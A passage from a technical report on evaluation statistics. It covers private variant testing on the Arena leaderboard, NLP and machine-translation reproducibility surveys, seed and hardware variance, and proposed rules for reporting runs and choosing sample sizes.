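The appendix works through two cases with 50 variants and 3,000 votes each. When the variants are identical, the standard deviation is 6.34 points and the gain is 17.7. When their true scores have a standard deviation of 20, the gain is 56, but this omits the noise from the votes, and the appendix's own formula gives 59 with it. These gains are somewhat too high because the appendix approximates the expected maximum as √(2 ln N), which is 2.80 for 50 draws. The exact value is 2.25, which lowers the gains to about 14 and 47 points. Under the same approximation,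 a gain of 50 points for 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 20, so that is probably the spread behind the figure.

For identical variants, Singh and colleagues' formula gives 14 points when calculated exactly, close to the 11 points from Arena's simulation, which started from real Arena data. The remaining difference between 11 and 50 comes from assuming that the variants differ in quality.

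Arena's note argues that a gain from real differences is not a bias. If one variant is better than the others, picking it out is what a benchmark is for. This is a good argument, and it is possible to calculate how much of the gain it covers. Suppose a company tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

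√(20² + 6.34²) = 21.0 points

The best of 27 draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured score should be about 42 points above the average variant's. About 38 of those points (20²/21.0², or 91%) reflect a better model, and the other 4 are luck. If the variants were identical, the winner would still score 13 points above the average, entirely by luck.

The 38 points are real in the sense that Arena's voters would go on preferring that model, so they support a model claim but not a method claim. Singh and colleagues show this with a second simulation, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer tests many variants and the stronger family's developer submits only one. Suppose the average variant of family A is 20 points worse than the average variant of family B. The best of 27 A variants would still be about 18 points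 better than an average B model. A customer choosing between the two released models should pick A's, but it would be wrong to conclude that A's developer had the better training method.

### Two pairs of real submissions

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site in March 2025, using models from Cohere, the company where most of them work. They submitted the same copy of Aya Vision 8B twice without telling Arena, and two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on some internal benchmarks. They made only two submissions per model to take up less of the voters' time.

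| Model | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different versions | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

Arena objected that the scores of the identical copies were within a reasonable confidence interval of each other. It quoted slightly different figures, 1069 and 1054, and said that Singh and colleagues had left out the intervals it had supplied. The paper now includes them, and Arena is right about this pair. If the intervals are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of the same model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

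Singh and colleagues wanted to show that a company could submit one model twice and keep the higher score, not that the copies differed. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, the company's expected advantage over submitting once is 6 points, enough to pass a model or two where scores are close. The overlapping intervals are consistent with this, because the same sampling error causes both the overlap and the advantage.

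The intervals of the two 32B versions overlap too, but the gap between them is 2.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably do differ in quality. Taken at face value, the two scores imply that the true scores of such variants have a standard deviation of about 24 points, close to the 20 in the appendix. But an estimate from a single pair could easily be several times too high or too low, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as extremes.

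### What the audit can establish

The audit gives good evidence that companies made very different numbers of attempts, which the public leaderboard did not show. It cannot show how the models would have ranked without private testing. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not measure how much those scores varied or how far the released variant stood above the rest. Correcting the leaderboard would require those scores or new votes on the released models.

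New votes help only if the company releases the model it tested. In April 2025, LMArena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena added that Meta "should have made it clearer" and said it would also list the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The published score was for a different model, not an inflated estimate of the public model's quality.

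Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues found that testing three variants instead of one raised a company's share of Arena's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure how much such data helps, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on three mixtures of training examples. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Results on ArenaHard correlate closely with Arena rankings, so the gain is some evidence about scores from human votes. Arena objected that it is no evidence at all, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues did not test how much the Arena data would raise a score on the live site.

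The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, if Arena had capacity. It also said that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say they learned that other companies were testing several variants only when they asked the organisers in November 2024 why Cohere's model was appearing so rarely. They say Cohere had tested nothing privately before 2025 and that the variants they counted were part of their experiments. Both accounts could be accurate, because a policy open to every provider can still mainly benefit those that know about it and have many variants to test.

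Both sides had something to gain. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere or its research arm, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose that they have submitted models to Arena and that this experience prompted the study. Arena depends on the criticised companies for models to rank, and since the dispute it has begun selling them an evaluation service. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service, launched in September 2025 for AI companies and other businesses, had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026. The calculations above use figures that both sides published, and they do not depend on either side's motives.

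### Arena's policy since the audit

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently, including those of withdrawn models, and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per provider at a time. Arena has done neither. As of late October 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets providers test multiple variants of an unreleased model "subject to our system's constraints". Arena sends the results only to the provider, which may withdraw a model during the test. For public models, Arena will not pause the test and always publishes the score.

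Arena has added warning labels instead. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) introduced a "provisional" mark for models whose developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A company could still test ten variants and publish the best without any label. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" tag has applied since September 18, 2025 to every model that Arena tested anonymously before its release, whatever the number of variants. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, with no stated number, and it does not show how many variants the company tried.

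Other changes have made the leaderboard easier to check in some ways and harder in others. Arena now keeps a public list of models retired from battles, as Singh and colleagues had requested. The 2025 policy promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year, but the current policy promises only a fraction of the data. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required companies that want a score on the leaderboard before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the score. This rule covers the kind of mismatch that occurred with Llama 4.

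In May 2025 a rating normally needed 3,000 votes, or fewer if its interval was already narrow enough. Under the current policy it needs at least 1,000 and "typically more". Scores based on fewer votes are noisier, which increases the expected gain from picking the highest one. For 27 identical variants, that gain is 13 points with 3,000 votes each and 22 points with 1,000.

If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, fresh votes reduce this gain but don't remove it. After 1,000 fresh votes on top of the first 1,000, the released model would still have an expected advantage of about 11 points. Calculating the score from fresh votes alone would remove the advantage. Arena has done this kind of recalculation at least once, in July 2026, when it recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

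## What papers disclose and whether their scores can be reproduced

A research paper, unlike a leaderboard, has room to report how many models a group trained and how it chose the one it scored, but most NLP papers omit this. Researchers who try to reproduce published scores usually get different ones, and a lucky original run is only one possible reason.

### Fifty papers from 2018

*Show Your Work*, by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, checked fifty randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, one of the main NLP conferences, for ten details each.

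| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Division into training, validation and test sets | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters (at least some) | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of hyperparameter trials | 10% |
| Ranges searched | 8% |

Every paper gave at least one of the ten details, but none gave them all. In most cases a reader could set up something close to the winning configuration, but could not tell how many others it had beaten. Where validation scores are missing, anyone who rebuilds a model can check it only against the published test score, and each check uses the test set again.

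The percentages are rough, since 10% of fifty papers is five papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 22%. They also cover only what the papers report. If a group gave both methods twenty trials but forgot to mention it, the comparison was fair, but readers cannot check that. They also cannot apply the one-sided rule for unequal budgets, which requires knowing which method had more tuning.

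### What submitters said about their own papers

In 2020 the NLP conferences began to require a reproducibility checklist with every submission. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They found that accepted papers reported eight of ten reproducibility details more often than fifty papers from 2018 had. After that increase, the rates changed little from one conference to the next.

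The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Dodge and colleagues read the 2018 papers, while the later figures come from submitters' own reports. Of the later submitters, 45.9% said they linked to their code. At NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference, 38.8% said so, but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7% of submissions. If NLP submitters overstated by the same proportion, about 33% linked to their code, against 30% in 2018. However, the 2018 figure is for published papers, and many groups add their code only after acceptance, so the improvement could be larger than this comparison suggests.

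The checklist was also a poor guide to best-of-N reporting. Only two of the four conferences asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and none released the answers with the published papers. Submissions with a "yes" to every question were accepted less often than the overall trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of their submitters ticked every box without checking.

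### Copied scores in machine translation

Researchers comparing their method with a baseline can rerun the baseline or copy its score from an earlier paper. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and recorded how each one made its comparisons. Copying was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020.

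Almost all of the papers used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The score depends on how the scoring program splits the text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues scored the same translations from one Japanese–English system using several common ways of processing the text, and the BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8.

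Preparation of the training data also affects scores. An English–German system trained without sentences longer than 60 tokens scored 26.6, while raising the limit to 120 tokens gave 30.9. Researchers seldom mention this filter. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of all papers claimed that a method was better although the systems they compared had used different data, so almost every paper that copied a score had this problem.

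Significance tests became less common over the same period. Their use peaked in 2011 at 65% of papers and fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores contributes to the decline, because the test needs the other system's translations, which a copied score doesn't include. Many researchers relied on the size of the score difference instead, which can mislead. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in the Japanese–English output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, yet the bootstrap test found no significant difference. The bootstrap draws sentences with repeats allowed, so more than a third of its artificial test sets leave out the damaged sentence.

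In the last two years of Marie and colleagues' survey of machine translation papers, 38 of the 218 papers had all five problems. They relied on BLEU alone, copied scores from other papers, did not use the standard scoring program, ran no significance test and compared systems built on different data. The survey did not record how many times researchers trained each system, so it cannot show how often a reported score was the best of several. Even the papers with significance tests mostly supported claims about particular trained systems rather than the methods behind them, because the usual tests compare two fixed systems without retraining them.

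Rerunning the baseline avoids mismatched data but can leave it under-tuned. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph machine learning, a neighbouring field in which networks are trained on linked data such as molecules and social networks. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

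That figure overstates under-tuning because it compares results with the highest score published for each method, which is itself subject to the winner's curse. A paper with dozens of results also has dozens of chances to fall short, and Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, in 38.5% of cases the better published score would have closed at least half of the gap to the best method on that dataset.

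### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Code sharing was growing by 4.2 percentage points a year before NeurIPS introduced the first checklist in 2019, and by 5.8 points a year afterwards. Growth in hardware descriptions increased more, from 0.5 points a year to 7.6, so a checklist may have more effect on whether papers include details that few people would otherwise think to report.

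From these figures, Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They applied success rates from an earlier study rather than rerunning any experiments. In that study, Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of fifteen that shared only data. The 95% confidence interval for six out of seven is 49% to 97%, so the estimated share of reproducible papers is very uncertain, though the rise in sharing is not. None of the five conferences specialises in NLP.

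The survey also covered seven kinds of documentation, including pseudocode and software versions, but not the number of runs, error bars or the tuning budget. A paper can include everything needed to recreate one excellent run without disclosing that there were others.

The closest figure for language models comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 reviewers read 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks. They found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 2018, 10% of the EMNLP papers reported a distribution of scores, but the difference is not evidence of progress, because the new category is broader, the papers are of a different kind, and 16% lies inside the confidence interval for the older figure.

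Papers on benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) seem to give even less detail. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, which might have helped readers estimate how many evaluations a group could afford. The study is a pilot, as one person scored all twelve papers in a single pass.

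Some groups now state that they trained each model once. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports losses from single runs, without error bars, and describes this as common practice. Instead of repeating runs, the researchers checked that the same trends appeared across several model sizes and training set-ups. Most of the 2018 papers did not make clear whether their scores came from single runs.

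The evidence shows a large improvement in sharing code and data. But none of these surveys tracks from year to year how often papers on language models report repeated runs, or counts tuning budgets, so they don't show whether readers can now find out how many scores a group chose from.

### One question-answering model under many conditions

Shared code does not guarantee the same score. In *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, Crane (2018) took a small network that ranks sentences by whether they answer a question, kept its hyperparameters fixed, and changed one part of the computing set-up at a time. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct sentences rank near the top. The test sets are TrecQA, with 100 questions, and WikiQA, with 243.

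| Set-up | TrecQA | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Intel processor, one thread | 0.7495 | 0.6732 |
| Two to six threads | 0.7477 – 0.7495 | 0.6732 – 0.6802 |
| Different mathematics library | 0.7307 | 0.6773 |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the training software | 0.7234 | 0.6773 |
| Desktop graphics card, default settings | 0.7277 | 0.6604 |
| Data-centre graphics card | 0.7527 | 0.6852 |
| Another version of the model's own code | 0.6713 | 0.5543 |

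Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The exceptions came from some versions of the model's code and, on TrecQA, from the newer version of PyTorch. But researchers treated the method with the higher score as better, so a 0.02 change caused by the graphics card could decide which paper ranked first.

Every run in the table used seed 1234. When Crane trained the model with 200 other seeds, the gap between the best and worst scores was 0.039 on TrecQA and 0.071 on WikiQA. The median of the successive gains in published WikiQA scores was 0.008.

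The range over 200 runs is wider than the usual difference between two runs. If the scores are roughly normal, a range of 0.071 implies a standard deviation of about 0.013, and two runs of the same model would differ by more than 0.008 about two times in three. Most steps in the WikiQA record were therefore no bigger than the difference two seeds would often produce, provided the other models were about as noisy as this one. But over the whole record, the best score rose from 0.619 to 0.743, far more than seed noise can explain.

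Crane then reran the same 200 seeds on a GPU. A seed that did well on the CPU did not reliably do well on the GPU, with a rank correlation of 0.46 on WikiQA and 0.41 on TrecQA. However, the two distributions of scores did not differ significantly. Someone who switched hardware would therefore often have failed to reproduce a single score but would have reproduced the average.

### What counts as the same result

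Crane gives no formal definition of reproduction, but in practice checks whether the same code gives the same score. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues instead require that two groups with different implementations reach the same conclusion about which method is better, and that the claim include the tuning budget. Coakley and colleagues likewise require independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the original documentation.

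In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) take their definition of reproducibility from the science of measurement. Reproducibility is how closely repeated measurements agree under stated conditions, so it is a matter of degree. They distinguish reproductions under the same conditions, which recreate the system and its evaluation as exactly as possible, from reproductions under varied conditions, which deliberately change something.

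For the first kind, the review collected 549 pairs of original and repeated scores. In 36 cases the repeat produced no score, for instance because the code did not work. Of the other 513 repeats, 77 (15.0%) gave exactly the original score, 178 gave a better one and 258 a worse one. The review gives the share of identical scores as 14.03%, which is 77 divided by all 549 pairs. Among the scores that changed, about three fifths moved by more than 1% and a quarter by more than 5%.

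Most of the exact matches seem to come from one project. Wieling and colleagues chose ten papers with available code and data, and one master's student spent up to eight hours on each. Sixty of the 120 scores matched exactly, 34 differed and 26 attempts failed. If the review's 77 exact matches include those sixty, as its summary suggests, only 17 of its other 419 scores matched exactly.

Reproducing a score exactly confirms that it is genuine, but not that it is typical. Rerunning the same code with the same seed on the same machine can recreate a lucky run to the last digit.

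Among the repeat scores that differed from the originals, 59% were worse. Best-of-N reporting would produce an imbalance in this direction, but widespread selection on test scores would produce a larger one. If every original score had been the best of ten test scores and every repeat a single fresh run, about 91% of repeats would have been worse. Belz and colleagues call the cause unclear. People who rebuild a system from an incomplete description may also tune it less well than its inventors did. And since the scores come from only 34 pairs of papers, a few systems that are hard to reproduce could account for much of the imbalance.

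A score can change when an experiment is repeated while the result it supported still holds. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses a distinction from Cohen and colleagues between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. A project by Rodrigues and colleagues, included in the review by Belz and colleagues, illustrates all three. They rebuilt six systems from a 2018 contest in understanding arguments. Five of the six scores changed, by up to 0.036, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. When they reran the systems on a corrected version of the data, without clues that had given away some answers, the scores fell so far that the original results no longer looked like evidence of understanding.

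Researchers also judge similar reproduction results differently. Four teams tried to reproduce one paper on grading language learners' essays and found similarly large deviations, but only one called the attempt a failure.

When a reproduction fails, the original group may have done nothing wrong. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* cites earlier work that identified missing code and data as the main obstacle, which fits the gap between Gundersen's six out of seven and five out of fifteen. Crane's paper includes a mismatch that the random seed cannot explain, because the baseline has no weights to train and uses no random numbers. It simply adds up how rare the words shared by a question and a sentence are. An earlier paper had reported an average precision of 0.653 for it on TrecQA, and Crane got 0.701.

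## Proposed rules for reporting and comparing

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the problems described so far. Some only require a group to report numbers it already has, while others multiply the number of training runs.

### Reporting all the runs

Reimers and Gurevych proposed that researchers train each system with many seeds and publish the distribution of scores. This keeps a single lucky or unlucky run from misleading readers, but it requires one full training run per seed. A distribution can also reveal failed runs that an average hides. For example, Mosbach and colleagues ran the original BERT recipe on CoLA 25 times and got a mean of 45.6, but probably no run scored close to that, because failed runs score about zero and the best run scored 64.6.

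Reimers and Gurevych also compared score distributions over randomly drawn hyperparameter settings, which show how much a method depends on careful tuning. On name tagging, networks with a CRF as their last layer scored higher on average than networks with softmax. They also depended less on tuning, since their scores had a standard deviation of 0.60 points, against 0.82 for softmax.

A results table has no room for a plot in every cell, so many groups print the mean with an interval. This needs the same runs as a plot, and it prevents best-of-N reporting as long as the mean covers every run. The paper also has to define the interval, because the ten test scores of the invented name tagger could appear as 90.0 ± 0.41 (standard deviation between runs), 90.0 ± 0.13 (standard error of the mean) or 90.0 ± 0.29 (95% confidence interval for the mean). With three runs and the same standard deviation,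 the confidence interval would be ± 1.02.

### Disclosing and equalising the search

Readers can judge whether a baseline was under-tuned only if they know how much tuning each method received. *Show Your Work* therefore recommends reporting the number of trials, the range searched for each hyperparameter, how the researchers chose their settings, and a summary such as expected validation performance. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues stress that these rules concern reporting and don't require extra experiments. Following them takes a few lines of text and a search log. Manual tuning is harder to disclose because few people count the settings they tried and abandoned.

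Giving every method the same budget goes further, because it removes unequal tuning instead of only revealing it, but it requires a new search for every baseline. A group that runs 30 trials on its own method and compares it with four others needs 120 more. Equal numbers of trials can still be unfair to a method with more hyperparameters. When the budgets are unequal but known, the one-sided rule from *Show Your Work* still allows a conclusion if the method with the smaller budget wins.

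### Validation scores and fresh test sets

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues wanted leaderboards to print the validation score beside each test score, which takes one more column. Anyone who rebuilt a model could then check it on validation data without using the test set again. This matters on GLUE, where the leading models were about a tenth of a percent apart but a model's validation and test scores could differ by one percent or more. Dodge and colleagues also praised one follow-up to BERT for publishing its distribution of validation results, which showed others how much tuning the tasks required. Reporting both scores gives no protection if a group also used the test set to choose its model.

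A fresh test set, used once after all choices are final, removes the winner's curse from the reported score. However, somebody has to write and label the questions, and a small set gives a noisy score. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 500 new questions give a 95% margin of ±3.5 points, and a margin of ±1 point takes about 6,100. The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues' photographs were, so the group has to rescore its baselines on them too. Where new questions are too expensive, the group can instead repeatedly split the existing ones into a half for choosing and a half for scoring.

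### Varying every source of randomness

Groups that repeat their runs often change only the starting weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much variation this leaves out. They studied BERT on two GLUE tasks, RTE and SST, and three other tasks: classifying photographs, labelling every pixel of an image, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They ran 200 trainings for each source of randomness in training, varying that source and fixing the others.

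The choice of data caused the most variation. Bouthillier and colleagues varied it by drawing training examples at random from the whole pool, with repeats, and testing on examples they had not drawn. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the data, and about as much as the order of the training examples. Hyperparameter search, run 20 times independently with each of three methods, caused about as much variance on average as the starting weights. On the classification tasks, the variation from the data roughly matched the usual formula for the sampling error of a test set, √(p(1 − p)/n), so much of it probably came from the limited number of test examples.

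In an ideal experiment, each repeat would rerun the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search. With a 50-trial search, ten repeats take about 500 training runs. A faster design searches once and reuses the settings, which takes about 60 runs. In one set of experiments, 100 repeats took 1,070 hours with the ideal design and 21 hours with the faster one.

The cheap design has a weakness that extra runs cannot remove. All its runs share one set of hyperparameters, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, then

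variance of the mean of k runs = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

Suppose V is 1 and ρ is 0.2. The mean of ten runs then has a variance of 0.28, and the mean of a hundred has a variance of 0.21. Adding more runs can't bring the variance below 0.2, which five ideal repeats would reach.

Varying more sources of variation at once lowers the correlation between runs and makes their mean more reliable, without requiring more runs. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, 100 runs were worth at most about two ideal repeats. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, 100 runs were worth between 2 and 100 ideal repeats, depending on the task.

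### The probability that one method beats another

The difference between two means is a poor guide to how often a user would notice it. Bouthillier and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B. Under Reimers and Gurevych's second definition, A is better if this probability exceeds one half. Bouthillier and colleagues also want it to be large enough to matter, and suggest a threshold of 0.75.

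1. Draw a new data split and new seeds, and train both methods on that split, with the same seeds where this makes sense.
2. Repeat this at least 29 times and record the share of pairs that A wins.
3. Draw the same number of pairs from the results, with repeats allowed, and recompute the share. Do this many times and take the middle 95% of the shares as a confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

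The condition on the lower end of the interval guards against a lead that is due to luck, and the condition on the upper end filters out differences too small to matter. With 29 pairs, A has to win at least 20 to pass. That is only 69% of the pairs, but the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, which meets both conditions.

Bouthillier and colleagues get the number 29 from a formula that limits false alarms and missed improvements to 5% each. Each 5% limit contributes 1.645, the corresponding value of the normal distribution:

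N ≥ ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)) )² = 28.9

The formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. The procedure above compares only matched pairs, so it uses less information. If A's true probability of beating B is 75%, A will win 20 or more of 29 pairs about 83% of the time, so the test will miss the improvement in about 17% of experiments instead of 5%. Reducing the miss rate to 5% requires more pairs.

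In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues compared this test with two common practices. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false alarms and missed about 75% of the improvements that met the 0.75 standard. Comparing averages over 50 runs, and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement, gave few false alarms but missed about 90%. The new test gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30%, even with the design that takes less compute. Comparing averages did badly mainly because the fixed threshold ignored how noisy each benchmark was. An ordinary t-test would avoid that problem because it adjusts its threshold to the noise.

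Fregonara and colleagues followed this design in their study of tuning on test data, and chose 30 searches per model to meet the minimum of 29. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the design does not suit contests with hundreds of entrants, because correcting for so many comparisons makes the threshold very strict. The choice of winner is then partly arbitrary.

### Tests over questions and tests over runs

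The usual bootstrap is a test over questions, so it supports only a claim about the particular trained models. A test over runs, such as a t-test on the scores from several seeds, assesses whether the lead would hold after retraining. It supports a claim about the method, but only for the questions in the test set.

A difference can be significant across test questions but not across seeds, or the reverse. The best and worst of Reimers and Gurevych's 86 reruns of Ma and Hovy's tagger differed significantly across questions (p < 0.0001 after correcting for the number of seeds), even though the method was the same. Conversely, a hundred runs on a 30-question test can show convincingly that a method does better on those 30 questions, without showing that it would do better on others.

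*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives figures for the difference. It compares two kinds of network that learn to act in small simulated grid worlds, one with a memory and one without, and tests them on 64 maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only those maps, and 178 if it covers new maps of the same kind. Estimating the memoryless network's own score on new maps to within 5 points would require more maps, because 64 leave too much uncertainty however many seeds are run.

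Bouthillier and colleagues' test accounts for noise from both the seeds and the choice of test examples, because each pair of runs uses a new data split. A group that keeps the standard split needs a method such as the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test examples together.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs should follow from the smallest difference worth detecting. For a test over runs, the number for each system is approximately

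n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / δ²

Here σ_A and σ_B are the run-to-run standard deviations and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test detects a true gap of size δ 80% of the time.

The two name taggers had standard deviations of 0.241 and 0.176 points, and their published scores were 0.27 points apart. If the true gap were also 0.27 points, the formula would give 7.85 × 0.0891 / 0.0729 = 9.6, so each tagger would need ten runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for smaller gaps, and the chance that one run of the better system beats one run of the other.

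| True gap (points) | Runs per system | Chance that the better system wins a single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 10 | 82% |
| 0.20 | 18 | 75% |
| 0.17 | 25 | 72% |
| 0.10 | 70 | 63% |

The gap of 0.17 is the difference between the medians in the reruns. Reimers and Gurevych could detect it because they had at least 41 runs of each tagger. It falls just short of the 75% standard. The formula squares the gap, so halving it quadruples the number of runs needed. A t-test, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviations, needs about one more run than the table shows. With three runs of each system, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.27 is only about 35%, even if the standard deviations are known exactly.

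Researchers who have run each system only once can still test whether two scores differ significantly if someone else has measured the systems' standard deviations, σ_A and σ_B. The scores must differ by at least 1.96 × √(σ_A² + σ_B²). For the taggers, this threshold is 0.58 points, more than twice the published gap.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. When both methods train on the same splits, their scores tend to be positively correlated, and the variance of the difference is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.5, detecting a gap of 0.27 between the taggers would take about 6 pairs, and detecting a gap of 0.10 would take 37. Sharing only the seed for the starting weights helps little when the architectures differ.

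The calculation is only as accurate as the standard deviations used in it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating them from a pilot of about ten seeds. Three seeds are too few. The three Greek runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With a standard deviation of 4.4, a group would need 13 runs of each of two recipes to detect a 5-point gap between them. At the ends of the interval, it would need 4 or 482 runs of each. Even with a ten-seed pilot, the highest estimate of the runs needed would be about seven times the lowest.

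*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses the same formula to estimate how many seeds it takes to compare how equally two versions of a speech recognition model serve different groups of speakers. The model is built on a language model of about two billion weights and was trained with six seeds. The paper measures two gaps between groups. One is the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. The other, the normalised gap, is the difference between those two rates divided by the overall rate. The table gives the seeds needed for each version, at 80% power, to detect a change of 0.5 or 1.0 in each measure.

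| Groups and measure | Standard deviation | Seeds for a change of 0.5 | Seeds for a change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 |

The number of seeds required therefore ranges from one to 94 for the same model and training data. Part of that range comes from using the same change, 0.5, for every measure. This is more than four standard deviations of the normalised gap for ethnicity, but less than half a standard deviation of the accent ratio. A requirement of one seed also assumes that somebody has already measured the noise, which took six seeds. The researchers consider the figures accurate only to an order of magnitude, and read 94 as "more than anyone will train". When they increased the training data from 460 to 960 hours of speech, the number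 of seeds required for the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. A seed budget based on one experiment may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

### What the checklists require now

Conferences have turned some of these proposals into questions that submitters must answer. *Show Your Work* surveys fifty papers for ten details and includes a checklist covering the same ten. The NLP conferences adopted an expanded version of that checklist in 2020.

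That version has since become part of the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system of the main NLP conferences, updated in October 2024. The checklist has 18 questions under five headings, and its questions about experiments apply directly to best-of-N reporting. Submitters must state whether they reported their total computing budget, which under the guidance should include all experiments, not only the final runs. They must also state whether they described the hyperparameter search, including which dataset they tuned on. Another question covers error bars and whether readers can tell a single run from a mean or a maximum. Under its guidance, papers should also report validation scores beside test scores.

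Submitters may answer "no" if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. Submissions that systematically leave out both the reasons and the relevant section numbers face rejection without review. The checklist does not ask whether the baselines received as much tuning as the new method. It also covers error bars and transparency about the type of score in one question, so a group that ran everything once and said so clearly could reasonably answer either "yes" or "no".

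NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, also has a compulsory checklist. According to its handbook, NeurIPS (2026), the checklist is part of the paper template and does not count towards the nine-page limit. According to an undated copy of the instructions, *paper information checklist*, the answers appear with the published paper. Authors may answer "no", for example if they left out error bars because they "would be too computationally expensive".

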